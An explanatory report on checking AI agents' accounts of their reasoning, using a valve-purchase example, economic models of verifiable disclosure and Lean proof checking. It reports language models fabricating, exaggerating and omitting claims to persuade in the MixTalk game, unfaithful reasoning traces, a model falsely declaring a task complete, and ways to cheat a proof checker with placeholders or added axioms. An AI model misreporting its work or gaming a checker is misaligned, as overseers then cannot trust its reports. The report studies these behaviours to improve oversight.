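# Partially verifiable artifacts: what can and cannot be checked about an agent's stated reasoning

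## The parts of an agent's account of its reasoning

A partially verifiable artifact is an account of a decision in which the recipient can check some claims but not others. It may be a report, a proof, a piece of code, a log, or the reasoning an AI system wrote on its way to an answer. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses the phrase for messages between trading agents that pair a few checkable fields with a line or two of free text, but it also fits most of what AI agents write about their own decisions. For example, a purchasing agent's memo may quote suppliers' prices and say, "I chose this supplier because of the price." Anyone who has the suppliers' offers can check the prices, but has no record against which to check the stated reason.

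The distinction matters because people now give agents open-ended work in settings such as financial services and critical national infrastructure, two examples from the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). The person responsible for the result often has to start from the agent's own account of it.

### What an agent writes and what a user sees

A language model is a program that continues text by computing, from its input, a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selecting one, adding it to the text and repeating. An agent is a language model in a loop with other software. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues writing. In a small example from *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, a user asks about the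 weather in Paris. The model generates brief reasoning and a request for a weather lookup, the lookup returns 20°C and sun, and the model writes an answer to the user using that result. Larger agents browse the internet, run code and work with other agents in the same way, over many more rounds.

The brief reasoning before the lookup is a trace, also called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives a typical example in which a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem (25 + 144 = 169) to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the 13 in the last step without working it out again. Traces often improve performance for this reason. Overseers can also read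 them, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring them for signs of an intent to misbehave, while acknowledging that some misbehavior will go undetected.

Customers of the large AI companies mostly do not see the trace. Anthropic returns a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. Its newest models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 generation, describes a similar arrangement, with a summary available on request. In one of its examples, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but cannot read. OpenAI also has a family of models, gpt-oss, that anyone can download and run. For these, however, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks those who offer the models to others to return the raw trace unless a request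 excludes it.

An explanation written after the decision is a separate text, which the model generates from whatever its input contains when someone asks for it. That input may no longer include the trace. In OpenAI's example of a multi-step conversation, the system carries the questions and answers forward but discards the reasoning. Older Claude models lose their earlier reasoning once the user sends a new message, while newer ones keep it by default. An agent without its trace has to reconstruct its reasons from the visible record, as an outsider would. An agent that still has the trace can consult it, but its explanation will still have its own omissions.

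"The agent's reasoning" may refer to the trace, another model's summary of the trace, or an explanation written later. Checking one of these texts does not necessarily verify the others.

### An example: 10,000 valves

Suppose a manufacturer needs 10,000 valves and lets a purchasing agent choose between two suppliers, A and B. The agent can open the company's files, which hold both suppliers' quotes, B's safety certificate, a sales brochure from B and the company's purchasing rules. The rules require the lowest bid from a supplier that has a valid safety certificate and can deliver by the date needed. The agent picks B and gives the purchasing manager a note with eight claims:

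1. B quotes $4.10 per valve and A quotes $4.60.
2. B therefore saves $5,000.
3. I looked up B's safety certificate at 14:02.
4. B will deliver on time.
5. Under the purchasing rules B should be chosen.
6. I chose B because of the price.
7. B's sales brochure in my files did not influence me.
8. I wrote this text before deciding.

The agent is the sender of this artifact and the manager is its receiver. A checker is anything that tests one of the claims, such as the manager, a spreadsheet, a program that checks proofs or a second language model.

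### Verifiable for whom?

A claim is verifiable if the receiver can reliably determine whether it is true, with the access and budget available and without trusting the sender. Otherwise it is unverifiable, though it may well be true. Whether a claim is verifiable therefore depends on the receiver's situation as well as the claim.

Whether someone can check a claim depends most obviously on what they have access to. A manager who has both quotes can verify claim 1 in a minute, but the note alone is not enough. The quotes don't help with claim 6, but an engineer who can rerun the agent with different prices can test it. The AI company has access that neither of them has. Anthropic, for instance, attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each block it returns, and its system uses that copy to confirm that Claude produced the block. The customer stores the copy and sends it back but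 cannot read it.

The definition requires a procedure that reliably tells true from false, and showing a trace to a clever reader is not enough to meet it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a test in which a jury of language models received the original code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, but classified cases no better than always guessing the most common class. A rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the test gave no evidence that the trace added anything.

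Even when a working procedure exists for checking a claim, the claim may usually go unchecked because the receiver audits only some of what it is sent. Bańka and Chudziak write an artifact as a pair *r* = (*c*, *t*), where *c* is a set of structured claims that a program can at least partly check and *t* is a short explanatory text. In their simulated trading desk, *c* draws on four types of claim: the trader's intent, whether the risk is within the limit, whether a second measure of exposure is within bounds, and the trader's confidence. The receiver audits a message with probability *q*, and an audit covers *B* of the four types, drawn at random. The probability that any one type is checked is therefore *q* × *B*/4, which is 7.5% when *q* = 0.3 and *B* = 1.

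Finally, whether a claim can be checked depends on when the check is made. No procedure can settle on the day of the order whether B will deliver on time, but a month later a look at the loading dock can. Bańka and Chudziak assume that an auditor can immediately compare every claim with an unambiguous truth, and they acknowledge that outside a simulation the truth may be fuzzy or arrive late. For one of their four claim types, the trader's declared intent to hedge or to speculate, the assumption also depends on the simulation having a record of the intent. Their auditor can check it because the program that sets up each round assigns an intent and stores it. The valve company's records don't include the agent's reason for preferring B.

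### Four questions about one note

A receiver can ask four different things about an account like this.

- **Content:** are the statements true, and is the argument valid? Validity means that the conclusion follows from the premises, whoever made the argument and however they found it.
- **Origin:** did the text come from the model it is said to come from, in response to the stated input and at the stated moment? This is the text's provenance.
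- **Cause:** did the stated reasons produce the decision?
- **Omission:** did anything that mattered go unmentioned?

Three of these correspond to conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a trustworthy chain of thought, which must be procedurally sound, causally relevant and complete. This report adds origin, which is necessary for agents because several models, a summarizer and a user can all put text into the same record.

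The questions have independent answers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that a model can write detailed steps that a third party can easily confirm but that have no causal link to its answer. Its answer can also depend heavily on steps too vague for anyone to check. In the valve case, an example of the first would be a memo with correct arithmetic from an agent whose choice was actually based on the brochure. An example of the second would be a trace that reads "B looks like the usual pick, go with B", which may be the agent's real reason but gives the manager nothing to test.

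| Claim | Question | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The two prices | Content | Comparison with the suppliers' own quotes |
| 2. The $5,000 saving | Content | Arithmetic |
| 3. The lookup at 14:02 | Content | A log that the agent cannot edit |
| 4. Delivery on time | Content | Waiting; until then, only B's past record |
| 5. What the rules require | Content | Applying the rules to facts already checked |
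| 6. Price as the reason | Cause | Reruns with the prices changed |
| 7. No influence from the brochure | Cause, omission | Reruns with the brochure removed |
| 8. Text before decision | Origin, cause | A time-stamped record, plus a test of whether the choice was still open |

Claim 2 is the easiest to check. The difference of $0.50 times 10,000 valves is $5,000, so the step from claim 1 is valid. It would still be valid if B's real quote were $4.40 and the actual saving were $2,000. Claim 5 needs more care because its premises are scattered over the note. The rules require B to have a valid certificate, but in claim 3 the agent reports only that it looked the certificate up, and it never states in the note that the certificate was valid. A hurried reader is likely to assume this without noticing, while a checker that works through the rules one by one would find the missing premise.

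Claim 3 is about something the agent did, so the evidence has to come from a record outside the agent's control. *Tool calls* can provide that evidence if someone logs them. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft circulated at the internet's main standards body, proposes auditable records of agent conversations, partly so that reviewers can detect mismatches between reasoning traces and actions. A log entry at 14:02 would confirm that the agent opened the document, but other checks would be needed to establish how the agent interpreted it.

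Claim 4 will eventually have a definite answer, but that answer will be only weak evidence of how well the agent reasoned. Suppose careful reasoning picks suppliers who deliver on time in 90% of cases and careless reasoning does so in 80%, and the manager starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the valves arrive on time, the probability that the reasoning was careful rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), about 53%. If they arrive late, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), about 33%, a larger but still inconclusive shift. Either way, the manager learns something about the quality of the choice and almost nothing about whether price was the real reason for it.

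Claims 6 and 7 call for an intervention test, which changes an input or a part of the trace and observes whether the decision changes. For claim 6, an engineer could make A the cheaper supplier, leave everything else alone and run the agent again. Models select their words partly at random, so one rerun proves little. The engineer needs a batch of reruns, and the budget limits how many are possible. Removing the brochure tests claim 7 in the same way, but this test is possible only because the manager knows about the brochure. If the note hadn't mentioned it and nobody had thought to look through the agent's files, nobody would have known to remove it. Omissions are hard to check because they could involve any influence the receiver has not thought of.

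For claim 8, a record kept by the company that runs the model could show that the text came before the purchase order, but the model may have chosen the supplier before it wrote the text. Yu and colleagues found that, on some tasks, small models had effectively settled on an answer before they wrote any reasoning. The claim also depends on who "I" is. If the manager is reading a provider's summary, a model that took no part in choosing a supplier wrote it. The same doubt applies to claims 3, 6 and 7, so the question of who wrote the text affects the whole note, even though only claim 8 is explicitly about it.

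A manager who has compared the quotes and redone the sum can issue a certificate, a statement of which properties a checker tested, by which method and under which assumptions. The certificate would cover only claims 1 and 2, so it would be a mistake to approve the whole note because of it. It is much harder to say whether any collection of such certificates could establish how the agent decided.

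### Convincing and faithful

An account is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the decision, and convincing if readers believe it. Correct figures and orderly steps make a note convincing, and a model can supply both regardless of what produced its decision. If the brochure had persuaded the agent, the note could be the same word for word. That would undermine only claims 6 and 7, which the manager is least able to check, and would not change whether claims 1 to 5 are true.

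Barez and colleagues illustrate the gap with the triangle. If the question includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where the number came from. That error is easy to catch because the sum is wrong. If the hint were correct, the derivation would contain no errors but would still omit the number's source. Experiments have found that real models leave out such influences, yet many researchers accept traces as accurate accounts of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

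Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly, requiring the reasoning to be correct as well. Requiring only accuracy about the process has the advantage that an account of a bad decision can still be faithful. "I chose B because its brochure called it the industry leader" would be a poor reason to spend $41,000, but if it were the agent's actual reason, the manager would learn more about the agent from it than from the eight claims.

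## What a partly checkable message can convey when the sender wants to persuade

An agent can write a convincing note regardless of what produced its decision, so a receiver needs to know how much it could learn from the note if the agent cared only about winning approval. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, with sellers, job applicants and company managers as the senders. In their models, the sender has private information, called its type, and sends a message to a receiver, who then acts. Each side knows what the other wants. The economists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side would do better by changing only its own. How much the receiver learns in equilibrium depends largely on what it can check.

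### Cheap talk

Sending cheap talk doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff, and nobody can verify the message. If the sender wants the same decision whatever its type, cheap talk conveys nothing. Suppose one message made the receiver more likely to say yes than any other. Every sender would send it, including those the receiver ought to turn down, so the receiver would have no reason to respond to it.

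Some information gets through when interests partly coincide, as Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982. Suppose a quantity *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to *t*. The sender knows *t* and wants an action 1/20 higher, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. The most informative equilibrium has only three messages: *t* is below 2/15, between 2/15 and 7/15, or above 7/15. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the range. A sender at the border of 2/15 would like the action 11/60, which is exactly as far from the lowest midpoint (4/60) as from the next one (18/60), so it is indifferent between the two messages. Exact reports would not be an equilibrium, because if the receiver believed them, the sender would add 1/20 to every one.

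### Disclosure and unraveling

At the other extreme, the sender can prove anything true and cannot lie, but it may stay silent or be vague. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) model a message as a set of possible states that must include the true one. A seller whose product has quality 0.7 may say "0.7", "at least 0.2" or nothing, but not "0.9".

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed that a sender in such a setting cannot hide low quality by staying silent. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the buyer pays whatever quality it expects. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay 0.5, so sellers above 0.5 would do better to prove their quality. Only sellers below 0.5 would then stay silent, and the buyer would pay them 0.25. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would then disclose too, and the price paid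 to silent sellers would halve again. No positive cutoff *t* is stable, because a seller just below it gets almost *t* by disclosing and only *t*/2 by staying silent. Economists call this process unraveling, and it ends with the buyer treating silence as proof of the worst quality.

The argument depends on the receiver's response rising smoothly with its opinion. Titova and Zhang point out that it can fail when the receiver can only accept or reject, as is usual for someone approving an agent's recommendation. Suppose the buyer wants the product only if its expected quality is at least 0.6. In one equilibrium, every seller above 0.2 proves the statement "my quality is at least 0.2". The average quality of those sellers is 0.6, so the buyer buys. Sellers above 0.6 have no reason to prove more, because they already make the sale. The buyer receives only proven statements, yet 40% of the time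 it buys a product it would have refused with full information.

Disclosure costs can also keep senders silent. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, a 2026 paper on company managers, full disclosure fails only if some managers would be worse off after paying the cost than if they had revealed the worst possible news for free. The paper allows the cost to vary, but a constant cost *c* shows the effect. If quality is uniformly distributed, a seller at the cutoff *t* gets *t* − *c* by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent, so *t* = 2*c*. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps every seller with quality below 0.2 silent.

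### When the sender may have no evidence

Some senders also withhold evidence when the receiver can't be sure they have any, a case that Ronald Dye analyzed in 1985. Let quality again be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the seller has evidence of it with probability 1/2. A seller without evidence has to stay silent and cannot prove that it has none. A seller with evidence will choose to stay silent if its quality is below some cutoff *t*.

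The buyer now hears silence from two groups. Sellers without evidence have probability 1/2 and average quality 1/2. Sellers with evidence of a quality below *t* have probability *t*/2 and average quality *t*/2. The expected quality after silence is therefore

(1/2 × 1/2 + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (1/2 + *t*/2) = (1 + *t*²) / (2(1 + *t*)).

A seller exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between proving *t* and staying silent, so this expression must equal *t*. That gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A seller who could prove a quality of 0.3 stays silent and receives 0.41. Sellers without evidence lose as a result, because their average quality is 0.5 but they also receive only 0.41. About 71% of all sellers stay silent, and about 29% of those are hiding evidence.

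If the seller has evidence with probability *p*, the same steps give *t* = *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* = √(1 − *p*). The cutoff falls to 0.24 when *p* is 0.9 and to 0.09 when *p* is 0.99. A receiver can therefore make silence more revealing without checking any more claims, by establishing that the sender had the evidence, for example with a log showing that the agent opened a document.

### Senders who can make only some claims

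Most real messages lie between these extremes because a sender can get away with some false claims but not others. Green and Laffont (1986) modeled this in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* by giving each type θ a set *M*(θ) of types it can claim to be. The receiver announces a rule that assigns a decision to each claim, and the sender picks the claim in its set that leads to the decision it prefers most.

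Without verification, a result called the revelation principle simplifies the search for a good rule. Whatever the receiver can achieve with some rule, it can also achieve with a rule under which telling the truth is the sender's best choice. Green and Laffont found that partial verification preserves this principle only under what they called the nested range condition:

if θ′ is in *M*(θ), then *M*(θ′) is contained in *M*(θ).

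In words, if one type can pass as another, it can also pass as anything that the other can pass as.

*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) retells their counterexample in full. It needs only three types, which can be thought of as job applicants at levels 1, 2 and 3. Level 1 can claim to be level 1 or 2, level 2 can claim to be level 2 or 3, and level 3 can claim only level 3. These ranges do not nest, because level 1 can claim to be level 2, and level 2 can claim to be level 3, but level 1 cannot claim to be level 3. Every applicant prefers being hired. Levels 1 and 3 get a payoff of 15 if hired and 10 if not, while level 2 gets 10 if hired and 5 if not. The employer wants to hire only levels 2 and 3.

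The rule "hire whoever claims level 3" achieves the employer's goal. Applicants at level 2 exaggerate and get the job, while those at level 1 cannot claim level 3. If everyone is to tell the truth, the rule must hire applicants who claim level 2, since those at level 2 deserve the job. But then applicants at level 1 will claim level 2 and get hired too. No truthful rule achieves the employer's goal, so an employer who insisted on literal honesty would make worse hires than one who expected a known amount of exaggeration.

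Strausz repairs the principle by separating what the sender says from the evidence it must show. The applicant claims level 2, and the employer then asks for a level-3 certificate, which a level-2 applicant can produce and a level-1 applicant cannot. In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) similarly let the receiver choose a test after hearing the claim, and they also cover tests that senders pass only with some probability. If every sender can always pass as itself, the nested range condition becomes an inequality: the chance that level 1 passes as level 3 must be at least the chance that it passes as level 2 times the chance that level 2 passes as level 3. If each single step works 60% of the time, level 1 must be able to pass as level 3 at least 36% of the time. A weak test can still deter lies if the punishment for failing is severe enough. Ball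 and Kattwinkel note that with arbitrarily severe punishments, an imperfect test works essentially as well as a perfect one. Such punishments are harmless only if honest senders never fail the test.

Evidence that the sender can hide but not forge meets the nested range condition. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) studies an agent that knows the profits of several projects, can understate but not overstate them, and has its own favorites. Suppose there are two projects, with profits uniform between 0 and 1 and unrelated to the agent's preferences. If the agent could lie freely, no rule would earn more than 1/2 on average, the same as picking at random. With evidence, the best rule always permits project 2 and permits project 1 only if the agent proves a profit of at least 1/2. The agent then takes its favorite among the permitted projects.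 This raises the average profit to 9/16, which is three-eighths of the way from 1/2 to the 2/3 that someone who knew both profits would average.

Such neat solutions are not available in general. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that without the revelation principle, finding the best rule is NP-hard, even with only two outcomes and senders with identical preferences. This rules out a fast general algorithm unless P equals NP.

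### Two facts and one check

A receiver often has time to check only part of what it hears. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) work out the best way to use a single check. Their sender knows two independent numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each uniform between 0 and 1. The numbers could be an applicant's performance in two earlier jobs. The sender always wants the receiver to accept, while the receiver wants to accept only if *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1. The receiver can check one of the two numbers and can punish a lie only by rejecting the request.

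A receiver who ignores the message does best to look up *x*₁ and accept if it is at least 1/2. The receiver then wrongly accepts senders whose *x*₁ is at least 1/2 but whose total is below 1, and wrongly rejects those whose *x*₁ is below 1/2 but whose total is above 1. Each group forms a triangle of area 1/8 in the square of possible types, so the receiver errs with probability 1/4.

Letting the sender choose which number to show reduces the receiver's errors, but only if the receiver sets a higher standard than it would for a number it picked itself. Suppose the receiver accepts anyone who can show a number of at least *z*, where *z* is 1/2 or more. It then wrongly rejects senders with both numbers below *z* and a total of at least 1, a triangle of area (2*z* − 1)²/2. It wrongly accepts senders with one number above *z* and a total below 1, two triangles with a combined area of (1 − *z*)².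 At *z* = 1/2 the two errors again add up to 1/4, because everyone now shows their better number. Their sum is smallest at *z* = 2/3, where it is 1/18 + 2/18 = 1/6.

To show that no cleverer rule beats 1/6, Glazer and Rubinstein prove what they call the L-principle. Take three types that form an L in the square:

- (*i*, *j*), whom the receiver should accept;
- (*i*, *s*), who has the same first number and whom the receiver should reject;
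- (*t*, *j*), who has the same second number and whom the receiver should also reject.

The probability that the receiver decides wrongly about type (*i*, *j*) is μ(*i*, *j*). Under every rule, μ(*i*, *j*) + μ(*i*, *s*) + μ(*t*, *j*) ≥ 1.

For the proof, let *m* be the best message for (*i*, *j*). After hearing *m*, the receiver decides without a check, looks up the first number or looks up the second, each with some probability. If it then rejects (*i*, *j*), it has made an error about that type. If it accepts without a check, it would also accept the other two types if they sent *m*. If it accepts after seeing *i*, it would also accept (*i*, *s*), who can send *m* and show the same *i*. If it accepts after seeing *j*, it would likewise accept (*t*, *j*). Every case therefore involves an error about at least one of the three types. The probabilities of these cases add up to 1, so the three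 error probabilities add up to at least 1. If an undeserving type has a better message than *m*, the sum only rises.

The bound of 1/6 follows from filling the square with such L's. The deserving types with both numbers below 2/3 form a triangle of area 1/18. Subtracting 1/3 from either number gives an undeserving type, so each point of the triangle forms an L with its two shifted copies. The errors over the triangle and its two copies must therefore total at least 1/18. Each of the two triangles of wrongly accepted senders belongs to a similar family of L's, and the three families do not overlap. The total error is therefore at least 3/18, or 1/6, which the rule with the 2/3 standard achieves.

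### When to choose the check at random

In that example, checking a number at random would not help. If the receiver asked for both numbers and then looked up one at random, every undeserving sender could tell the truth about one number, inflate the other and be accepted half the time. Half of all senders are undeserving, so the probability of error would be 1/4. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that fixed standards suffice when types are uniform on the square, a higher number always favors acceptance, and the set of types the receiver should reject is closed and convex (any mixture of two types in the set is also in the set).

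Random checks help when neither fact is very informative alone. In another of their examples, a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one of them. Each witness is equally likely to have given any of ten versions, so there are 100 possible pairs, and the judge should release the suspect in the 90 where the versions differ. The judge asks the lawyer for both versions, then tosses a coin to decide which witness to investigate. A lawyer with a real contradiction always passes. In the ten cases without one, the lawyer must misreport at least one witness and is caught half the time, so the judge errs in 5 cases out of 100 on average. Any rule without randomness produces at least 9 errors per 100 cases.

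If the lawyer instead wants to show that the witnesses agree, the request is undeserving for 90 of the 100 pairs, and the coin toss would let through half of those requests. The judge makes fewer errors by rejecting every request, which is wrong only in the 10 deserving cases. In general, rejecting everyone errs with the probability δ that a request deserves acceptance, and random checking errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these never exceeds 1/3, so a receiver who can perfectly check one of two facts can always keep the error rate at or below 1/3.

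In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) consider a sender who presents the evidence it prefers. They prove that in this setting randomness never improves on the best fixed rule. They explain that in their model from two years earlier, randomness works as a verification device. The sender has to give a full account before it knows which part the receiver will check, so the receiver gets more information than it verifies. A person auditing an agent would therefore collect the full account first and then pick the item to check at random.

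When the sender picks the evidence, the receiver can still gain by restricting which selections count. Suppose five facts each support the sender's position with probability 1/2, the receiver wants to accept if at least three do, and the sender can show only two. If the receiver accepts any two supporting facts, the error is 10/32, because all ten cases with exactly two supporting facts get through. Accepting only neighboring facts, such as the second and third, lowers the error to 5/32. The error falls to 4/32 if the receiver accepts either any two of the first three facts or the last two together. A sender with at least three supporting facts can then always show an acceptable pair, while a sender with exactly two can do so in only four of the ten cases.

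These models have a single sender. In 1995, Lipman and Seppi studied rival speakers who can prove only some of their claims, and debate between AI systems relies on a similar rivalry.

### MixTalk: language models as senders and receivers

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses a game called MixTalk to test whether language models behave like the senders in these theories. One model plays the sender and sees 12 or 24 attributes, each with a whole-number value from 0 to 4. The receiver has tools to check only half of the attributes. The sender chooses which attributes to make claims about, what values to claim, and how to argue for them in a short statement. The receiver may call between two and four tools in the 12-attribute game and between three and eight in the 24-attribute game, and then estimates all the attributes, including those the sender left out.

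The receiver's score rises with accuracy and falls with each check. For some attributes, the sender gains if the receiver's estimate is correct, and for others it gains if the estimate is high. Each claim the sender makes, true or false, lowers its score. If the receiver catches a false claim with a perfectly reliable tool, the sender loses its whole reward for that round, and the deductions for its claims still apply. Other tools are noisy and trigger no penalty. Both players know these rules and which attributes tend to go together.

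Mahmud and colleagues set the game in recruitment, medical insurance claims and used-car sales. In the used-car version, a buyer can check the service record but not how gently the last owner drove. At each size, they combined the three settings with five versions of the rules. Each of five models played every model as both sender and receiver, for 90 rounds per pairing and size. All five models now have stronger successors.

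The table below gives their measurements of the senders. Fabrication is the distance between claimed and true values on checkable attributes, exaggeration is the same distance on uncheckable ones, and omission is the share of attributes left out. All three measures weight each attribute by its importance to the sender's score.

| Sender | Fabrication (12 attributes) | Exaggeration (12 attributes) | Omission (12 attributes) | Omission (24 attributes) |
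|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Three of the five models distorted uncheckable attributes more than checkable ones, as the theory predicts, and GPT-5-mini did so most clearly. Gemini did the reverse in the smaller game but not in the larger one, where it scored 0.07 for fabrication and 0.21 for exaggeration. GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims, despite instructions to maximize its payoff.

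Lying gained the senders little. In the smaller game, Grok and GPT-5-mini both earned an average of 0.51, although GPT-5-mini fabricated only a fifth as much. GPT-4.1-mini earned 0.47 without making a single false claim. Kimi earned the most in the smaller game, 0.53, but its fabrications were detected and punished more often in the larger game, where Grok overtook it. How convincing the statements sounded did not indicate how honest they were. A language model judge rated Grok's justifications 3.94 out of 5 and GPT-4.1-mini's 3.84.

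To isolate the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues reran one pairing, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver, under the two classic extremes, cheap talk and disclosure. Under cheap talk, with all tools disabled and claims free, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. Under disclosure, the receiver automatically saw the true value of every attribute the sender mentioned. Fabrication largely disappeared, and Grok turned to omission, mentioning only what favored it. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure, less so in the mixed game and least accurate under cheap talk. The direction of these results agrees with the theory, but they come from a single pair of models. Some of the extra exaggeration under cheap talk may also have come from making claims free rather than from disabling the tools.

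Mahmud and colleagues report that models that are good senders tend to be poor receivers, and vice versa. Five models are few to support such a rule, and one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, ranked last in both roles. Their finding about how receivers use checks is more useful. They calculated which attributes the most successful receivers had checked and how often, and added these figures to the instructions for Grok, which had been checking too much. In the larger game, its average payoff rose by 6.5% and its spending on checks improved by almost 19%.

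### How far the assumptions fit AI agents

MixTalk's instructions gave the senders a goal and told them to persuade. The experiment therefore shows what models can do under such instructions, but not how often they try to persuade when reporting on ordinary work. A false report need not be strategic. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a game in which a model could stop and declare its quest complete, although only a different action completed it. The model made false declarations in 18 of 59 games, and in none of 58 after the experimenters added one sentence explaining what counted as completion. The simplest reading is that the model had misunderstood the rules. But the added sentence also made clear that a declaration earned nothing, so the result doesn't rule out that the model had expected to gain from one. The result also comes from a single system.

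The theories also assume that senders control what they reveal. *SNEAK* (2026) tested this with a game in which a model must help an ally identify a secret without giving it away to an opponent who is listening. The models were good at informing the ally but leaked much more to the opponent than human players did. A receiver facing such a sender may learn more than the equilibrium predicts, but relying on this would be unwise as models improve.

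Penalties are harder to carry over to agents at work. MixTalk tells its senders the exact penalty for a detected lie and which tools can detect one. An agent at work knows this only if its operator supplies the information or it learned it in training, and a penalty it doesn't know about cannot deter it. Glazer and Rubinstein's results carry over more easily in this respect because their receiver can do nothing worse than reject a request. Their error rates are also the worst case for a receiver who follows the optimal rule, since they are calculated for a sender who exploits the rule perfectly. If an agent sometimes reports honestly even when lying would help it, the number of undeserving requests accepted can only fall.

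In Dye's model, chance determines whether the sender has evidence. An agent with tools partly decides this for itself, since it can avoid opening a file that might contain bad news. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) addresses a version of this problem and recovers the revelation principle for agents that both report and act in private. For the result to hold, the receiver must guard against combinations of private actions and reports, such as skipping a search and then truthfully reporting that nothing turned up.

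All these models also assume that the sender knows its own type. This is reasonable when the type is a price or test result that the agent has just read, but much less so when it is the agent's reason for a decision, which the agent may not know and usually cannot prove. In Dye's terms, *p* is then close to zero and the cutoff is close to 1/2, so the receiver learns almost nothing from the agent's silence about an influence. The purchasing agent's denial that a brochure swayed it is cheap talk unless someone can rerun the decision.

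## Checking that the steps of the argument are valid

A receiver can check an argument's validity more thoroughly than anything else in an account, even when the sender would write anything to win approval, because validity does not depend on who makes the argument. In mathematics, a computer can do the whole check.

### What a proof checker does

A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so a program can check them all. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean, the most popular system for this among mathematicians. A new proof can cite any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Lean's shared library. Formal proofs used to take people years to write. Hales estimates that one, for a theorem about packing spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.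 AI had generated 13 million lines for it in 11 days.

Lean takes a statement and a proof of it. Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means twice some whole number. The proof takes two even numbers, 2*j* and 2*k*, gives *j* + *k* as the number whose double is their sum, and cites a library theorem for 2*j* + 2*k* = 2(*j* + *k*). A small program called the kernel then checks that *j* + *k* is a whole number, that the cited theorem gives exactly this equation, and that nothing remains to be proved. Claim 2 of the purchasing agent's note, the $5,000 saving, is simpler. In cents it is the statement (460 − 410) × 10,000 = 500,000, which the kernel can confirm by calculating the left side.

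When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (statements assumed without proof) in the files. The kernel needs no information about where the proof came from, so the verdict is the same whether a language model found it by careful thought, by copying or by trying a million guesses. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel as "untrusted search", including code that a language model wrote.

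An ordinary Lean session does not protect against a sender who cheats. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for them. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry", a placeholder that Lean treats as an axiom, or can add an axiom that simply assumes the result. Both show up when the receiver runs a command that lists every axiom the theorem depends on. Code in the proof files can also tamper with Lean or with the user's computer. The tool comparator therefore builds the proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel again outside that environment, and confirms that the proved statement matches one the receiver wrote separately. The receiver still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the isolated environment and the wording of the statement.

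*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), an account by a Lean developer, describes a short spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers as AI models became good at finding them. Developers responded by building more independent checkers, 36 so far, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try, without being asked, to exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem, though some people had worried that one might.

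### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

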